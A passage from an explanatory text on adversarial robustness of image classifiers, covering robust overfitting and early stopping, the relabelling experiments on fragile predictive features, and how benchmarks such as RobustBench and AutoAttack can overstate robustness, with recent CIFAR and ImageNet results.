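|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues found the lowest errors in the table by looking at the test set, which made it a validation set. They therefore held out 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training pictures and kept the version of a smaller network that did best on those. Its robust test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% when they used the test set to choose. Choosing with the held-out pictures helped produce a more robust network, and the small difference suggests that choosing with the test set had caused little adaptive overfitting.

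Early stopping also accounted for much of the field's apparent progress. TRADES, a 2019 method, had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which researchers took to be a clear improvement on ordinary adversarial training. But that result depended on stopping training early, and when Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. When ordinary adversarial training was also stopped early, at its best point on the test set, its error was 42.3% with the same network design and attack.

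Other standard techniques against overfitting, such as penalising large parameters or covering parts of the pictures, did no better than early stopping. Combining early stopping with 500,000 extra pictures labelled by another classifier did better, reducing the robust error to 40.2%. This fits Schmidt's argument about data.

Adversarial examples can also help detect ordinary overfitting. *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples* describes a way to estimate a network's error from altered versions of the test pictures. If this estimate differs enough from the error on the original pictures, the network has probably overfitted to them. The method detected overfitting to ImageNet's training pictures but none to its test pictures, which agrees with the results from rebuilt test sets.

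### Predictive but fragile features

If adversarial examples came only from overfitting, enough data might eliminate them even with ordinary training. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of them exploit real regularities in the data that people can't see. For labels of +1 and −1, they call a feature f useful if

E[ y × f(x) ] > 0

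and robustly useful if this average is still positive after the worst permitted change to each input. In the example with 101 numbers, the average for each weak clue is 0.3 before the attack and −0.2 after it, so the clue is useful but fragile. The average for the first number falls from 0.8 to 0.3, so it is robustly useful.

Ordinary training rewards both kinds of feature. Like shortcuts, fragile features also raise the score on held-out items from the same source.

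To find out whether real pictures contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues did the following:

1. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and pick a class at random, such as "cat".
2. Change the picture slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label it "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new network on a whole set of such pictures, then test it on normal pictures with correct labels.

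The labels in this training set look random to a person, but the new network correctly classified 63.3% of the normal CIFAR-10 test pictures, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% after normal training. The small changes must have contained information that helps to classify normal pictures.

In a stricter version, every class always received the same wrong label, so all dogs might be labelled as cats. A network could then fit the labels by learning what dogs look like, but it would classify real dogs as cats. The network trained on these labels still got 43.7% of the test pictures right.

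This also helps explain why adversarial examples carry over between networks, since networks trained on similar data are likely to learn the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. The designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for a different network.

One objection to the experiment itself is that the altered pictures contain faint traces of the new class's robust features. Gabriel Goh showed that these traces account for a small part of the accuracy in the first version. They are less likely to explain the 43.7% in the second version, because the visible content of each picture there points to the wrong class.

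Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful about normal pictures. Fragile features therefore can't explain every adversarial example, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the exceptions "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one set of parameters.

Researchers also disagree about what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small parts of things people see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful in general. If they were as useful as natural features, a network should learn good all-purpose representations of pictures from them alone.

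The relabelling experiment is strong evidence that some useful fragile features exist, but it doesn't measure what share of adversarial examples depend on them. If the share is large, better ordinary training won't solve the problem, because a network that uses every predictive feature will use the fragile ones too.

### Defences that fit their list of attacks

A successful attack proves that a picture is vulnerable, but a picture that survives every attack tried may still be vulnerable to another, so accuracy against a list of attacks is an upper limit on robust accuracy. In the notation used for Goodhart's law, M = G + ξ, where M is the measured accuracy, G is the robust accuracy and ξ is the share of pictures for which a harmful change exists but the attacks found none. Unlike sampling error, ξ is never negative, and testing more pictures does not shrink it.

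Suppose one defence has a robust accuracy of 50%, and the attacks find a harmful change for 90% of the vulnerable pictures. Its measured accuracy is 55%. Another defence has a robust accuracy of 10%, but the attacks find a harmful change for 40% of its vulnerable pictures. Its measured accuracy is 64%, so a developer who relies on the listed attacks will choose the less robust defence. As in red teaming, a developer who keeps revising a defence until the listed attacks fail needs to test it with a different attack.

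Testing a classifier with a weak attack can make it look more robust than any classifier could be. Mądry and colleagues mention a 2015 paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban that used a one-step attack and reported 70% accuracy against changes of up to 0.7 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture a uniform grey, and no classifier can then do better than guessing.

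Mathematical proofs can guarantee that no permitted change to a picture will alter the network's answer. But Rice and colleagues note that proof methods don't always scale to large networks, so most evaluations still rely on attacks.

By late 2020, four published defences had robust accuracies below 2% when re-evaluated on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. The leaderboard tests every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed group of attacks, some of which use the network's parameters while others use only its outputs. According to *RobustBench*, the paper that describes the leaderboard, AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracies than the original publications in almost every case.

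AutoAttack is also a fixed set of attacks, so developers can fit their defences to it. The leaderboard's organisers therefore invite outsiders to submit attacks designed for particular defences, and they show the lowest known robust accuracy next to the AutoAttack score. Designing an attack for each defence is a better test, but it takes a lot of time and can't be standardised.

MeanSparse, an addition to networks that have already had adversarial training, shows why both columns are useful. In the April 2026 version of the leaderboard, it raised the AutoAttack score of the best CIFAR-10 network from 73.71% to 75.28%, but RobustBench lists the modified network's lowest known robust accuracy as 73.10%, slightly below the original network's AutoAttack score. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, it raised the score from 42.67% to 44.78%, but further attacks reduced that to 42.25%, again slightly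 below the original score.

### Recent scores and the effect of scale

On the early leaderboard, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 0.00%, Mądry's network had 44.04% and the best entry had 65.87%. The next table shows the best results found since. Its CIFAR figures are from April 2026, and its ImageNet figures are from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares robust networks with ordinary ones.

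| Dataset | Limit per pixel value | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 out of 255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 out of 255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4 out of 255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The ImageNet robust accuracy may be too high, because it was measured with AutoAttack on a network with MeanSparse added. Bunzel reports that the newest model on any of these leaderboards dates from 2024. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may have stopped submitting models.

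Much of the improvement has come with larger networks and more data. The best CIFAR-10 network, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), was trained on 300 million synthetic images, or 6,000 for each image in the original training set. The CIFAR-100 leaderboard allows a rough comparison of network sizes, since two methods each used both a smaller and a larger version of the same network design.

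| Synthetic training pictures | Smaller network, robust accuracy | Larger network, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million (2021 method) | 32.06% | 34.64% |
| 50 million (2023 method) | 38.77% | 42.66% |

For a given method, the larger network was more robust by 2.6 to 3.9 points. The rows differ by more, 6.7 to 8.0 points, but the number of pictures does not account for all of this difference because the methods also differed in other ways.

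Robust classifiers are still less accurate on unchanged pictures. In Bunzel's comparisons between robust and ordinary models with exactly the same network design, the robust versions scored an average of 7.9 points lower on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 average comes from only ten models, and the ordinary accuracies come from other publications and projects with different training recipes. This loss of accuracy isn't inevitable for every kind of data. Ilyas and colleagues give an example where a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training finds one that is perfectly accurate but not robust.

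### Other kinds of change

All these scores apply only to the changes the rule permits. Mądry's MNIST network was very resistant to changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, but its accuracy dropped sharply just above that limit. It was also somewhat resistant to changes limited by overall size instead of size at each pixel.

In the example with 101 numbers, the result reverses if the opponent may change only one number, but by up to 5. The classifier that sums the weak clues, which ordinary training would favour, is still right 99.4% of the time, because changing one clue lowers the average sum only from 30 to 25. The classifier that uses only the first number, which was robust to small changes in every number, now always fails because the opponent can reverse that number's sign.

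A rule based on pixel values also excludes many changes that people consider trivial. Moving a picture one pixel to the left makes almost no visible difference, but it can change pixel values along sharp edges by far more than 8. Training against small pixel changes therefore gives no guarantee for a shifted picture.
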